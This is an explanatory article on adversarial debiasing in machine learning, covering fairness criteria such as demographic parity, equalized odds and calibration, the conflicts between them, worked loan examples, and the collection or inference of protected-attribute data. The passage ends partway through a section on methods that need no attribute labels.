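# Adversarial debiasing: using one model to correct another's discriminatory outputs, and how it fails

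## What adversarial debiasing is and where it came from

Adversarial debiasing is a method of training a machine-learning model so that its decisions or scores reveal as little as possible about characteristics such as a person's sex or race. It uses two models. The predictor performs the intended task, such as estimating whether a loan applicant will repay, and the adversary guesses the applicant's sex or race from the predictor's output. Training improves the adversary's guesses while adjusting the predictor to make them fail. If even a good adversary ends up doing no better than chance, the predictor's output no longer depends on the characteristic in any way that this adversary could detect.

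Researchers call such a characteristic a protected attribute, meaning that decisions should not discriminate based on it. Adversarial debiasing uses a second model because the simplest protection, leaving the attribute out of the first model's inputs, usually doesn't work.

### Discrimination without the protected attribute

In July 2025 the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced a settlement with Earnest Operations, a private student-loan company (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The settlement's legal document, the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, describes how the company scored people who wanted to refinance their student loans. The model was at first a scorecard. Staff chose the inputs and weights that they expected to predict default, and applicants with higher totals got better interest rates. Until September 2017 one of the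 inputs was the Cohort Default Rate, a US Department of Education figure for the average rate of loan defaults at a particular college.

An applicant could therefore lose points because other people from the same college had failed to repay. According to the attorney general, Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than White applicants to be penalized this way. Earnest denies the allegations, and no court has ruled on them. Such a disparity can arise from using an applicant's college, even without any record of race.

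A permitted input that is correlated with the protected attribute, like this one, is called a proxy. People picked the proxy in Earnest's scorecard by hand, but a model that learns its weights from data will pick up proxies wherever they improve its predictions. It can also build a proxy from several inputs that look harmless separately. Edwards and Storkey (2015) wrote in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* that protected information can "leak" back into decisions whenever the remaining inputs depend on it at all. Lawyers and computer scientists call the result disparate impact. *Modeling Techniques for Machine Learning Fairness* (Wan, Zha and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes this from disparate treatment, where two people who differ only in the protected attribute get different decisions.

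*Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) uses a small artificial example to show how information about group membership leaks into predictions. Each imaginary person has an equal chance of belonging to group 0 or group 1, recorded as *r*, and has a hidden quality that averages one point higher in group 1. The model receives *r* and *u*, a noisy reading of the hidden quality, and predicts a yes-or-no outcome that depends on a second noisy reading. Ordinary training produced a score of about 0.7*u* + 0.7*r*, so belonging to group 1 raised the score as much as one extra point of *u*. Deleting *r* does not solve the problem, because *u* also averages one point higher in group 1.

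Training with an adversary gave a score of about 0.6*u* − 0.6*r* + 0.6. The weight on the group is now negative, and *u* − *r* has the same distribution in both groups, so the score no longer contains any information about *r*. But the model could cancel the proxy's dependence on the group only because it had the protected attribute as an input. A model of the same kind that received *u* alone would have had to ignore *u*, its only useful evidence, to make its score independent of the group.

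### The basic vocabulary

Most of the examples come from the Adult dataset, which researchers in this field use often. The task is to predict from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, with sex as the protected attribute. Zhang and colleagues tested their models on 5,421 women and 10,860 men from the dataset, and the percentages below are calculated from their published counts.

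The **base rate** is the share of a group that truly has the outcome being predicted. It was 10.9% for the women, 590 of whom earned more than $50,000, and 30.0% for the men, 3,256 of whom did.

The **true positive rate** is the share of people with the outcome whom the model identifies. Without debiasing, Zhang and colleagues' model identified 325 of the 590 high-earning women (55%) and 2,062 of the 3,256 high-earning men (63%). The **false positive rate** is the share of people without the outcome whom the model wrongly marks as having it. The same model wrongly marked 120 of the 4,831 women who were not high earners (2.5%) and 697 of the 7,604 men who were not (9.2%).

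Whether a false positive does harm depends on how the model is used. If "positive" means "will repay", a false positive gives someone a loan that a perfectly informed lender would have refused. If it means "will reoffend", a false positive wrongly labels someone a future criminal. Wan and colleagues cite a report that risk assessment tools made this error almost twice as often for Black defendants as for White ones. Someone has to decide which rates should match across groups, and the possible choices often conflict.

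A **loss** is a number that measures how wrong a model is, and training means reducing it. For yes-or-no questions, the usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. If an event occurs, a model that gave it a 90% probability has a loss of 0.11 on that case, while a model that gave it 10% has a loss of 2.30.

The **gradient** is a list of slopes, one for each of the model's weights. Each slope measures how much the loss would change in response to a small change in that weight. If raising one weight by 0.01 would raise the loss by 0.02, the slope for that weight is 2, and the training program lowers the weight a little. The program adjusts all the weights this way, thousands of times.

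A **representation** is the set of internal numbers that a model computes from an input before it makes its prediction. In *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017) used a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units, so their model represented each person in the Adult data as a list of 128 numbers. Nobody labels those numbers, and a person's sex may be recoverable from the list even though no single number stands for it.

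**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose an adversary trained to identify women scores two women at 0.8 and 0.4 and two men at 0.6 and 0.2. The woman has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs of a woman and a man, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

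### Two models with opposed goals

Adversarial debiasing adjusts the adversary's weights to lower the adversary's loss, and the predictor's weights to lower the predictor's own loss and raise the adversary's. A third of the people in the test set of Zhang and colleagues are women, so an adversary with no useful information can do no better than predict a one-third chance that each person is a woman, for an average loss of 0.64. A lower loss means that the predictor's output contains information about sex. Zhang and colleagues proved that if the best possible adversary cannot get below this level, the predictions are statistically independent of the protected attribute. The proof does not cover weaker adversaries, which are the kind people have in practice.

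A predictor can trivially defeat any adversary by giving everybody the same score, as Edwards and Storkey pointed out about their own version of the method. The predictor's own loss rules this out, since a constant score predicts badly. The developer chooses how heavily the adversary's loss counts relative to the predictor's.

That number matters because the two goals can be incompatible. A predictor that got every case in the Adult data right would mark 10.9% of the women and 30.0% of the men as high earners, so its predictions would be correlated with sex. Making them independent of sex therefore requires giving up some accuracy.

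### Origins

Training one network against another is older than its use for fairness. Edwards and Storkey trace the idea to 1991 work by Jürgen Schmidhuber, which used predictors to push the parts of a representation to be independent of one another. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) made the idea widely known. It aimed to produce realistic artificial data such as images. One network generates samples, and a second, the discriminator, estimates whether a given sample is real or generated. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the two to counterfeiters and police, each forcing the other to improve. In theory, the process ends when the discriminator gives every sample a probability of one half of being real. Fairness research adopted the use of a trained classifier to measure whether two sets of data differ. If the classifier cannot tell them apart,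 they are for practical purposes the same.

A few months later, Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) applied a similar scheme to a different problem in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, and Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) treated that problem at length in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*. A developer may have labeled examples from one source, such as film reviews marked as favorable or unfavorable, but need a model that works on another, such as book reviews. The researchers trained the network's internal representation so that a second classifier could not predict which source a review came from. To do this, they inserted a gradient reversal layer between the representation and the second classifier. The layer passes numbers forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by a negative number on the way back, so the training step that improves the classifier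 also makes the representation less useful to it.

Adversarial debiasing applies Ganin's method to a distinction such as "man or woman" instead of "film or book". Edwards and Storkey did this in 2015 and named Ganin's work as their inspiration. They tested their model on the Adult data, with sex as the protected attribute, and on about 100,000 US hospital records, with race as the protected attribute and readmission as the outcome. They scored each model by its accuracy minus a penalty for the gap in selection rates between groups. Their model scored significantly better in most cases than an earlier method that sorted people into clusters. They also hoped that one party could remove information about the protected attribute from the representation, and another could then build any predictor on top of it.

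Physicists developed a closely related method. In *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks*, Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer (2016) wanted classifiers for particle collisions whose scores would not shift with unknown experimental conditions, and they noted that this requirement is mathematically the same as fairness toward a continuous attribute. Their adversary's only input was the classifier's final output.

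Developers often know the protected attribute for only a few people, and Beutel and colleagues at Google studied adversarial debiasing under that constraint. They found that 500 labeled examples, 1.5% of their training data, were usually enough to significantly affect the fairness measures. They also found that the choice of examples shown to the adversary determined which kind of fairness the model moved toward.

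Zhang and colleagues combined these pieces into what most people now mean by adversarial debiasing. Their adversary receives the predictor's output and, for some fairness criteria, the true outcome as well. They conceded in a footnote that "debias" may not be quite the right word, since some bias may remain. On the Adult data, their method cut the difference in true positive rates between men and women from 8 percentage points to 1, while overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. The gap narrowed mainly because the rate for men fell from 63.3% to 56.5%, while the rate for women rose only from 55.1% to 55.4%. The false positive rates also converged, rising for women and falling for men.

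### Three arrangements

The history has left one name covering two designs, and a third approach often appears alongside them.

Louppe et al. and Zhang et al. apply the adversary to the predictor's outputs, so it receives only the final score. This constrains the output that affects people but not the hidden layers, which may still encode sex or race in full.

An adversary on the representation instead takes the model's internal numbers as input. This design was used by Ganin, by Edwards and Storkey, and by Beutel and colleagues. The Alan Turing Institute's reference page *Adversarial Debiasing* also describes it, and one of its examples is a credit-scoring model whose internal features do not reveal an applicant's race or age. Debiasing the representation is the stricter requirement, because if the representation holds no information about the protected attribute, no score computed from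 it alone can hold any. Beutel and colleagues thought it might reduce accuracy more for that reason. The Turing Institute warns that the technique is not formally guaranteed to remove bias, particularly where other inputs allow the attribute to be inferred. This is a large exception, because such proxies are the reason for using the technique.

The remaining arrangement, called post-processing, leaves the predictor as it is and adds a separate corrector that changes its scores or thresholds. Fairlearn's *Mitigation* guide describes one such method, published by Hardt, Price and Srebro in 2016, which uses an existing classifier and the protected attribute to calculate a score adjustment that satisfies the chosen criterion. In a simple case, a lender might approve one group at 620 points and another at 640. The corrector can be a short rule or a trained model, but it does not compete with the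 predictor. The approach suits an organization that has bought a system and cannot retrain it. Beutel and colleagues objected that such methods require each person's protected attribute at the moment of decision, when it is often unavailable. An adversary needs it only during training, as long as the predictor does not take the attribute as an input.

Free fairness software now commonly includes adversarial debiasing. Fairlearn's *Adversarial Mitigation* guide documents a Python version of Zhang and colleagues' method and warns that such models can be hard to train. The toolkit introduced in *AI Fairness 360* (2018) and the data-mining program Orange also include adversarial debiasing. In all three, the adversary receives the predictor's outputs.

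## Choosing what the adversary should equalize

The adversary's inputs and training examples determine which kind of fairness the predictor moves toward. When base rates differ, no useful predictor can fully satisfy every kind, so the developer has to choose before training begins.

### The criteria and their adversaries

In the formulas below, *A* is a person's group (1 or 2), *Y* is the true outcome (1 if the person has it, 0 if not), *S* is the predictor's score, and *Ŷ* is the yes-or-no decision based on that score. The vertical bar means "among people for whom".

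Demographic parity requires the same selection rate in both groups:

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 1) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 2)

The adversary for this criterion receives only the prediction. *Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2017) proves that how well the adversary can guess the group limits how unequal the decisions can be. The paper uses the balanced error rate, which is the average of the adversary's error rates on group 1 and group 2, so flipping a coin scores 50%. If the best possible adversary has a balanced error rate of 45%, no decision based on the same information can have selection rates more than 10 percentage points apart. This is because any decision can also serve as a guess about the group, with "approved" read as "group 1". A decision with a wider gap would guess the group better than the best possible adversary, which is impossible.

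Equalized odds compares only people who have the same true outcome. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, defined it as equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates:

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 1, *Y* = *y*) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 2, *Y* = *y*), for *y* = 1 and for *y* = 0

To enforce equalized odds, Zhang and colleagues give the adversary the true label along with the prediction. The adversary can then learn whatever the label reveals about the group, so the predictor only has to remove the information about the group that its output adds beyond the label.

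Equal opportunity uses only the *y* = 1 half of that formula. The developer trains the adversary only on people who have the outcome, such as applicants who would repay. When false positives cause the harm, as in predicting who will reoffend, the developer can instead train it only on people without the outcome.

Calibration by group requires a score to mean the same thing for everyone:

P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *A* = 1) = P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *A* = 2) = *s*

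If scores are calibrated in each group, then 70% of the people in each group who score 0.7 have the outcome, for example. Zhang and colleagues describe no adversary for calibration. Ordinary training tends to produce calibrated scores, because cross-entropy is lowest when each score equals the true probability given the inputs. If the inputs include the group, such scores are calibrated in both groups. Precision, the share of selected people who have the outcome, is a closely related measure.

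The adversary always receives the predictor's continuous score, because the gradient cannot usefully pass through a yes-or-no decision. The training target is therefore stricter than the fairness definitions require. If the score is independent of group, selection rates are equal at every cutoff, but a lender that uses a single cutoff only needs them to be equal at that cutoff.

### A worked example

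Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 500 people in group 1 and 200 in group 2 would repay, so the base rates are 50% and 20%. A lender's first model approves 80% of the people in each group who would repay and 10% of those who would not. A second model approves 30% of each group, so it has to be stricter than the first with group 1 and more lenient with group 2.

| | First model, group 1 | First model, group 2 | Second model, group 1 | Second model, group 2 |
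|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved and would repay | 400 | 160 | 280 | 180 |
| Approved and would default | 50 | 80 | 20 | 120 |
| Selection rate | 45% | 24% | 30% | 30% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 56% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 4% | 15% |
| Precision | 89% | 67% | 93% | 60% |
| Wrong decisions | 15% | 12% | 24% | 14% |

The first model satisfies equalized odds and equal opportunity, but it fails demographic parity because its approval rates for the two groups differ by 21 percentage points. Its approved applicants from group 2 are also much more likely to default than those from group 1. The second model satisfies demographic parity, but applicants who would repay have a 56% chance of getting a loan if they are in group 1 and a 90% chance if they are in group 2.

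Parity gaps also look different as ratios. McNamara and colleagues cite the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "80 percent rule," which divides one group's selection rate by the other's. The first model's ratio is 24/45, or 53%, and group 2 would need a selection rate of at least 36% to reach 80% of group 1's. Selection rates of 2% and 1% would also fail, with a ratio of 50%, but a developer who reports only the difference of one percentage point could miss this.

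The example also shows why adversaries for different criteria need different benchmarks. Of the 700 people who would repay, 71% are in group 1, compared with 38% of the 1,300 who would not. An adversary that receives the true label can therefore guess the group better than chance even if the prediction is useless. The label alone lowers its best average loss from 0.69 to 0.64. Zhang and colleagues' proof for equalized odds implies that the predictor succeeds if even the best adversary can't get below 0.64 when it also receives the predictor's output.

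### Why the criteria conflict

When both groups have the same error rates, each group's selection rate equals the false positive rate plus the group's base rate times the difference between the true and false positive rates. For the first model, that is 10% + 50% × 70% = 45% in group 1 and 10% + 20% × 70% = 24% in group 2. A model can therefore satisfy both equalized odds and demographic parity only if the base rates are equal or if it approves people who would repay and people who would default at the same rate.

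Equal precision conflicts with equalized odds as well. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the reason from a formula that holds for any yes-or-no classifier, where *p* is the group's base rate:

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × true positive rate

If two groups have the same precision and true positive rate but different values of *p*, their false positive rates must also differ. In the loan example, suppose the lender wanted 89% precision in group 2 while still approving 80% of the people who would repay. It could then approve only 20 of the 800 who would default, a false positive rate of 2.5%, compared with 10% in group 1.

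Chouldechova was responding to a public dispute about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organization ProPublica had reported that COMPAS had a much higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for White ones. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that its precision was the same for both groups. Of the 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, in Chouldechova's data, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the White defendants reoffended within two years. Both sides could be right, because with those base rates any cutoff that gives equal precision must give unequal error rates.

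The unequal error rates still do harm. Chouldechova worked out what happens if courts give everyone rated high risk a longer sentence. Among people who would not reoffend, the average sentence then differs between the groups by the gap in false positive rates times the extra length of the sentence. With a gap of 20 percentage points and 10 extra months, the difference is two months.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered calibration by group and two balance conditions, which require both groups to have the same average score among people who have the outcome and among people who do not. All three conditions can hold at once only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal.

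The proof is short, and the loan example can illustrate it. Let *x* be the average score of people who would default and *y* the average score of people who would repay. The balance conditions make *x* and *y* the same in both groups. Calibration makes the scores in each group add up to the number of people who would repay, which gives one equation per group:

500*x* + 500*y* = 500

800*x* + 200*y* = 200

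The only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, so everyone who would default scores 0 and everyone who would repay scores 1. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would describe the same line and have many solutions. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that nearly satisfying all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The argument doesn't depend on how the scores were produced, so it also applies to human judges.

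It also rules out combining calibration with demographic parity. Calibrated scores average 0.5 in group 1 and 0.2 in group 2, so they can't have the same distribution in both.

Kleinberg's result is about average scores, but a lender acts on decisions. Claire Lazar Reich and Suhas Vijaykumar showed in 2021 that calibrated scores can sometimes produce decisions with equal error rates. Precision would then differ between the groups, as Chouldechova's formula requires.

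### What demographic parity costs in errors

Demographic parity also sets a minimum error rate. If a model selects 45% of a group in which 20% have the outcome, at least 25% of its decisions about that group must be wrong. More generally, a group's error rate is at least the gap between its selection rate and its base rate, because false positives raise the selection rate and false negatives lower it.

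Call the error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂, the base rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the shared selection rate *q*. Then *e*₁ ≥ |*p*₁ − *q*| and *e*₂ ≥ |*p*₂ − *q*|. The distance from *p*₁ to *p*₂ can't be longer than the route from *p*₁ to *q* and on to *p*₂, and therefore

*e*₁ + *e*₂ ≥ |*p*₁ − *p*₂|

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved this for any predictor, however it was trained. At least one group must have an error rate of at least half the base-rate gap. In the loan example, the two error rates must add up to at least 30%. A lender that knew who would repay could reach that minimum by approving 35% of each group. It would turn away 150 people in group 1 who would repay and approve 150 in group 2 who would default.

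The bound applies to the sum of the two groups' error rates under parity, which includes mistakes a real model would make anyway. The first model's error rates sum to 27%, so moving to parity must add at least 3 percentage points. The second model's sum to 38%, 11 points more than the first's. The bound also gives both groups equal weight, whatever their sizes, whereas a very high error rate in a small minority can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged.

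If parity holds only approximately, the floor on the sum of the two groups' error rates is the base-rate gap minus the remaining parity gap. Zhao and Gordon tested adversarial debiasing on the Adult data, where the base-rate gap was 19.7 percentage points. Without an adversary, selection rates differed by 18.9 points and the error rates summed to 27.5%. Weighting the adversary's loss at 5 cut the parity gap to 3.2 points and raised the sum to 29.5%. Increasing the weight to 50 narrowed the gap only to 2.8 points, while the sum rose to 36.0%. Most of the reduction in the parity gap therefore added little error, but the last 0.4 points added much more. At a weight of 5 the floor was only 16.5%, so the loss of accuracy depended much more on the training and the data than on the bound.

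*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) discusses an alternative, accuracy parity, which requires equal overall error rates across groups. A perfect predictor satisfies it even if the base rates differ. But it lets a model make mostly false positives in one group and mostly false negatives in the other. In lending, that can mean one group gets undeserved loans while the other gets undeserved refusals. Zhao and Gordon proved that removing group information from a representation helps with accuracy parity if nearly the same decision rule is best for both groups. In their experiment on the Adult dataset, the adversary helped very little, with a difference in error rates of 11.5 percentage points without it and between 10.6 and 11.6 with it.

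### Removing group information outright or within each outcome

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, applied these results to representations. A developer can remove group information outright, so that the representation has the same distribution in both groups, or remove it within each outcome class, so that the distributions match among people who have the outcome and, separately, among people who do not.

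Parikh and colleagues' first proposition is that outright removal guarantees demographic parity, as long as the later parts of the model do not use the group. The second is that outright removal limits accuracy when base rates are unequal. This is the error bound again, which they credit in part to McNamara, Ong and Williamson's *Costs and benefits of fair representation learning* (2019). The third is that removal within each outcome class guarantees equalized odds. They note that none of these propositions is new. Their contribution is to connect them to the common goal of a representation that reveals nothing about the group.

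The fourth proposition concerns base rates that change after training. Suppose that the share of group 2 who would repay rises from 20% to 40%, but that those who would repay and those who would default each look the same to the model as before. The second model in the loan example still approves 90% of those who would repay and 15% of those who would default, so its selection rate in group 2 rises from 30% to 45%. Its selection rate in group 1 stays at 30%, so parity is lost even though the model hasn't changed. The first model's selection rate in group 2 also rises, from 24% to 38%, but its true and false positive rates stay the same. The equality produced by removal within each outcome class therefore lasts through this kind of shift, unlike the parity produced by outright removal.

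To test the propositions, the researchers made 1,800 runs on five tabular datasets. They kept the natural base rates in one condition, equalized them in another, and widened the gap in two more by deleting 50% or 75% of the positive cases from the group with the lower base rate. For these runs they used fair normalizing flows, which transform each group's records so that the resulting distributions match. They chose flows over adversaries because adversarial training had failed to remove patients' sex from the representations in their chest X-ray tests. The results therefore show what happens when removal largely works, which an adversary may not achieve.

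The table gives their averages with half of the positive cases deleted from the group with the lower base rate. Each cell lists the results for no removal, outright removal and removal within each outcome class, in that order. The equalized-odds gap measures how much true and false positive rates differ between the groups, and the AUROC is for the model's main task.

| Dataset and protected attribute | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap | AUROC |
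|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.40 / 0.04 / 0.17 | 0.28 / 0.40 / 0.08 | 0.89 / 0.79 / 0.86 |
| Dutch census, sex | 0.30 / 0.01 / 0.27 | 0.05 / 0.31 / 0.03 | 0.90 / 0.71 / 0.89 |
| Communities and Crime, racial composition | 0.43 / 0.05 / 0.40 | 0.20 / 0.28 / 0.28 | 0.85 / 0.67 / 0.85 |
| Taiwan credit, sex | 0.07 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.08 / 0.14 / 0.01 | 0.75 / 0.68 / 0.75 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.21 / 0.02 / 0.10 | 0.15 / 0.11 / 0.04 | 0.71 / 0.64 / 0.69 |

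The conflict is clearest in the Dutch data, where the task is to predict who has a high-level occupation. Outright removal nearly eliminated the parity gap, but it opened a large gap in error rates where there had been almost none, and AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.71. Removal within each outcome class kept the error rates nearly equal and barely reduced accuracy, but most of the parity gap remained. The equalized-odds gap after outright removal was still 0.27 with the natural base rates of 33% for women and 62% for men, so the deleted cases don't explain the result.

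Results on the other datasets were less uniform. On COMPAS, outright removal slightly reduced the equalized-odds gap. On Communities and Crime, removal within each outcome class increased it, but that test set had only 400 rows, and the results varied widely between runs.

The cutoff matters even more. The researchers chose the one that maximized the true positive rate minus the false positive rate on separate data. With the standard cutoff of 0.5, outright removal increased the equalized-odds gap only on the Dutch data. On Adult the gap fell from 0.39 to 0.06, largely because the model now selected very few people from either group. The theorems rule out equal error rates under outright removal when base rates differ and the model remains informative, but they don't imply that removal will make an already unequal model worse.

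Removal within each outcome class worsens calibration. The precision gap rose from 0.27 to 0.34 on the Dutch data and from 0.18 to 0.40 on Adult. On Adult, the difference between the groups in how far average scores were from actual outcomes also rose, from 0.02 to 0.15.

The shift experiment agreed with the fourth proposition. The researchers trained models on data with equal base rates and tested them on data with increasingly different base rates. With outright removal, the parity gap grew from 0.02 to 0.19. With removal within each outcome class, the parity gap grew from 0.01 to 0.32, but the equalized-odds gap stayed small, moving from 0.05 to 0.03.

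Parikh and colleagues conclude that developers should generally avoid outright removal unless the base rates are nearly equal, and that there is no reason to prefer it to removal within each outcome class. This is good advice for a developer who wants equal error rates and trusts the recorded outcomes, but whether those conditions hold depends on the case.

### Which criterion fits which case

A developer can't choose among these criteria from the data alone. Each can be checked with three columns: the group, the true outcome and the prediction. Hardt and colleagues proved that situations with different causes, which people might judge differently, can produce the same three columns. Choosing a criterion therefore also requires knowing how the outcomes came about and what the decision does to people.

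Equalized odds fits best when the recorded outcome is reliable and both kinds of error do harm, as in diagnosing a disease that a later test can confirm. A perfect predictor always satisfies it, so better data can improve fairness and accuracy together. Hardt and colleagues argue that it also gives decision makers the right incentive. If a lender's model works badly for group 2, the lender must accept equally high error rates in group 1 until it improves the model, so it shares in the harm. People in group 1 are harmed too, a problem known as leveling down.

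Outcome labels can also be too coarse. Suppose men with a disease tend to have more severe cases than women with it. As Parikh and colleagues point out, removing all information about sex among the sick then requires giving the same representation to men and women whose cases differ in severity. A doctor relying on the resulting score would lose information that matters for treatment.

Equal opportunity is the more natural choice when the main injustice is rejecting people who deserve approval. Hardt and colleagues' examples are loans, college admissions and promotions. Because equal opportunity is a weaker constraint, it usually reduces accuracy less. But it doesn't limit differences in false positive rates, and a false positive, such as a loan that someone can't repay, may hurt the borrower as well as the lender.

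Calibration matters most when a person uses the score to make a decision. If a score of 0.7 means a 70% risk for one group and a 50% risk for the other, a judge or doctor has a reason to treat people with the same score differently by group, as Kleinberg and colleagues observe. But calibration is a weak protection by itself. A lender could score everyone at their group's average risk, such as 0.5 for group 1 and 0.2 for group 2, and the scores would be perfectly calibrated even though they depend only on group membership.

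Demographic parity has the most critics. Hardt and colleagues, following earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and others, object that it rules out a perfect predictor when base rates differ. They also object that a company could satisfy it by choosing qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other at the same rate. This can happen without bad intentions if the company has little data on the second group.

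Demographic parity still suits some purposes. Chouldechova considers it appropriate in hiring and admissions, where law or policy may call for proportional selection, but hard to justify in predicting who will reoffend. It is also the only one of the four criteria that a developer can enforce without knowing outcomes. McNamara and colleagues propose a scheme in which a credit bureau removes group information from its records before a bank uses them. The bureau may not know who repaid the bank's earlier loans, and without that information it could not train an adversary for equalized odds.

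The case for parity is strongest when the recorded outcomes are themselves products of discrimination. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 people in each group do good work, but managers recorded all 500 in group 1 as good workers and only 200 in group 2. A model that reproduces the records exactly makes no errors when measured against them, so it satisfies equalized odds, equal opportunity and calibration. Yet it selects 50% of group 1 and 20% of group 2, passing over 300 good workers in group 2.

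Demographic parity rules that model out. Under the error bound, parity must still produce error rates summing to at least 30%, but those errors are measured against the records, so selecting half of each group could be exactly right. However, parity does not guarantee that the model will find the 300 people the managers overlooked, and a model trained on the managers' records has little information about who they are.

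## Getting protected-attribute data and permission to use it

An adversary learns by comparing its predictions with the correct answers, so the developer needs to know the sex, race or other protected attribute of at least some people in the training data. A developer without these records can infer the attribute from other data or choose a method that doesn't require it. Both alternatives introduce errors, and the law may restrict any of these options.

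### Recorded attributes

Hospitals and census bureaus usually record sex and race, but lenders often don't. In the US, Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the federal law against discrimination in lending. It both limits the collection of protected information and sets duties to collect it for monitoring, according to *12 CFR Part 1002*, an online guide from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Asking without a permitted reason is itself risky. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, a rule published in April 2026, treats a lender's question about marital status or age as direct evidence that the lender may have considered it.

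Another federal rule requires many small-business lenders to collect data on race and ethnicity, and the CFPB has set January 1, 2028 as the compliance date. A 2026 revision dropped the detailed subcategories, so an adversary trained on these records can't protect a smaller group within one of the broad categories.

Developers may need protected-attribute labels for relatively few people. In experiments by Beutel and colleagues, 500 labels were usually enough to make a difference. The researchers trained the predictor on everyone's income but gave the adversary the sex of only 500 to 4,000 people. They also varied which people they included in the adversary's data, and they ran each experiment ten times.

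Training the adversary on equal numbers of women and men worked much better than using a sample with the data's own mix, which was about two-thirds men. The gaps between the sexes shrank more and the results varied less between runs, although accuracy also fell further. An adversary trained only on high earners narrowed the gap in true positive rates the most, while one trained only on low earners narrowed the gap in false positive rates the most. Training on equal numbers of high and low earners narrowed both of these gaps and the gap in selection rates.

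However, a sample with equal numbers of each outcome does not quite enforce demographic parity. The first model in the loan example approves 80% of applicants who would repay and 10% of those who would default, in both groups. If half of each group in the adversary's sample would repay, the model approves 45% of each group in that sample, and the adversary detects no disparity to correct. Among all applicants, the model still approves 45% of group 1 and 24% of group 2. A developer who wants demographic parity should therefore keep each group's real mix of outcomes in the adversary's sample.

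Collecting a balanced sample can take a lot of labeling. Only 1,179 of the 32,561 people in Beutel and colleagues' data were high-earning women, so a random sample of 500 would contain about 18. To find 250 of them, a developer would have to learn the sex of about 6,900 people chosen at random. Choosing only from the high earners, whose incomes are already in the data, would reduce that to about 1,700.

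Testing can require more labels than training. A true positive rate estimated from 18 high-earning women would typically be off by about 12 percentage points, twice the 6-point gap the researchers started with.

### Attributes inferred from names and addresses

A company that has names and addresses can estimate race from them. The usual US method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts with the racial makeup of people who share a surname, taken from census figures, and adjusts it for where the person lives:

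P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

The symbol ∝ means that the products must still be scaled to add up to 1. Suppose half of the people with the applicant's surname are Black and half are White, and the applicant's neighborhood is home to 2 of every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 of every 10,000 White Americans. The products are 0.5 × 0.0002 for Black and 0.5 × 0.0001 for White, so the estimated probability that the applicant is Black is two-thirds. The formula assumes that, within each race, surnames are unrelated to where people live.

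Even if that estimate is exactly right, labeling everyone with this surname and neighborhood as Black would be wrong a third of the time. BISG tends to work better for groups with distinctive surnames, including many Hispanic and Asian Americans. Black and White Americans share many surnames, so their estimates depend heavily on neighborhood, and BISG tends to miss Black people who live in mostly White areas.

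The effect on an adversary depends on whether these errors are related to the decisions. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 White people apply for loans, and the lender approves 40% of the Black applicants and 60% of the White applicants. The inferred labels mark 400 Black applicants as White and 100 White applicants as Black. If the lender approves mislabeled people at the same rate as others of their race, the gap between the inferred groups is 11 percentage points instead of the true 20. The errors hide almost half of the disparity, but a predictor that closed the 11-point gap would also close the real one, as long as the errors stayed unrelated to its decisions.

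With BISG, the mislabeled people probably do differ from the rest. Black applicants in mostly White neighborhoods may have higher incomes than other Black applicants, for example. Suppose that after debiasing, the lender approves these shares of each set of people:

| | Labeled Black | Labeled White |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 50% of 600 | 60% of 400 |
| White applicants | 50% of 100 | 46% of 900 |

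Each inferred group now has an approval rate of 50%, so an adversary for demographic parity detects no difference between them. But the lender actually approves 54% of the Black applicants and 46% of the White ones.

Companies use inferred race despite such errors. Meta, for example, uses it to correct its ad delivery. A developer can reduce the risk by checking the inferred labels against self-reported race for a sample of the same applicants. Training the adversary on the estimated probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels may also help, because uncertain cases then count for less.

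### Methods that need no attribute labels

*Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaced attribute labels with text in which people describe themselves. Its data came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, and its model predicted whether users would rate an answer as helpful. The answer writer's profile might mention a job, hometown or native language.

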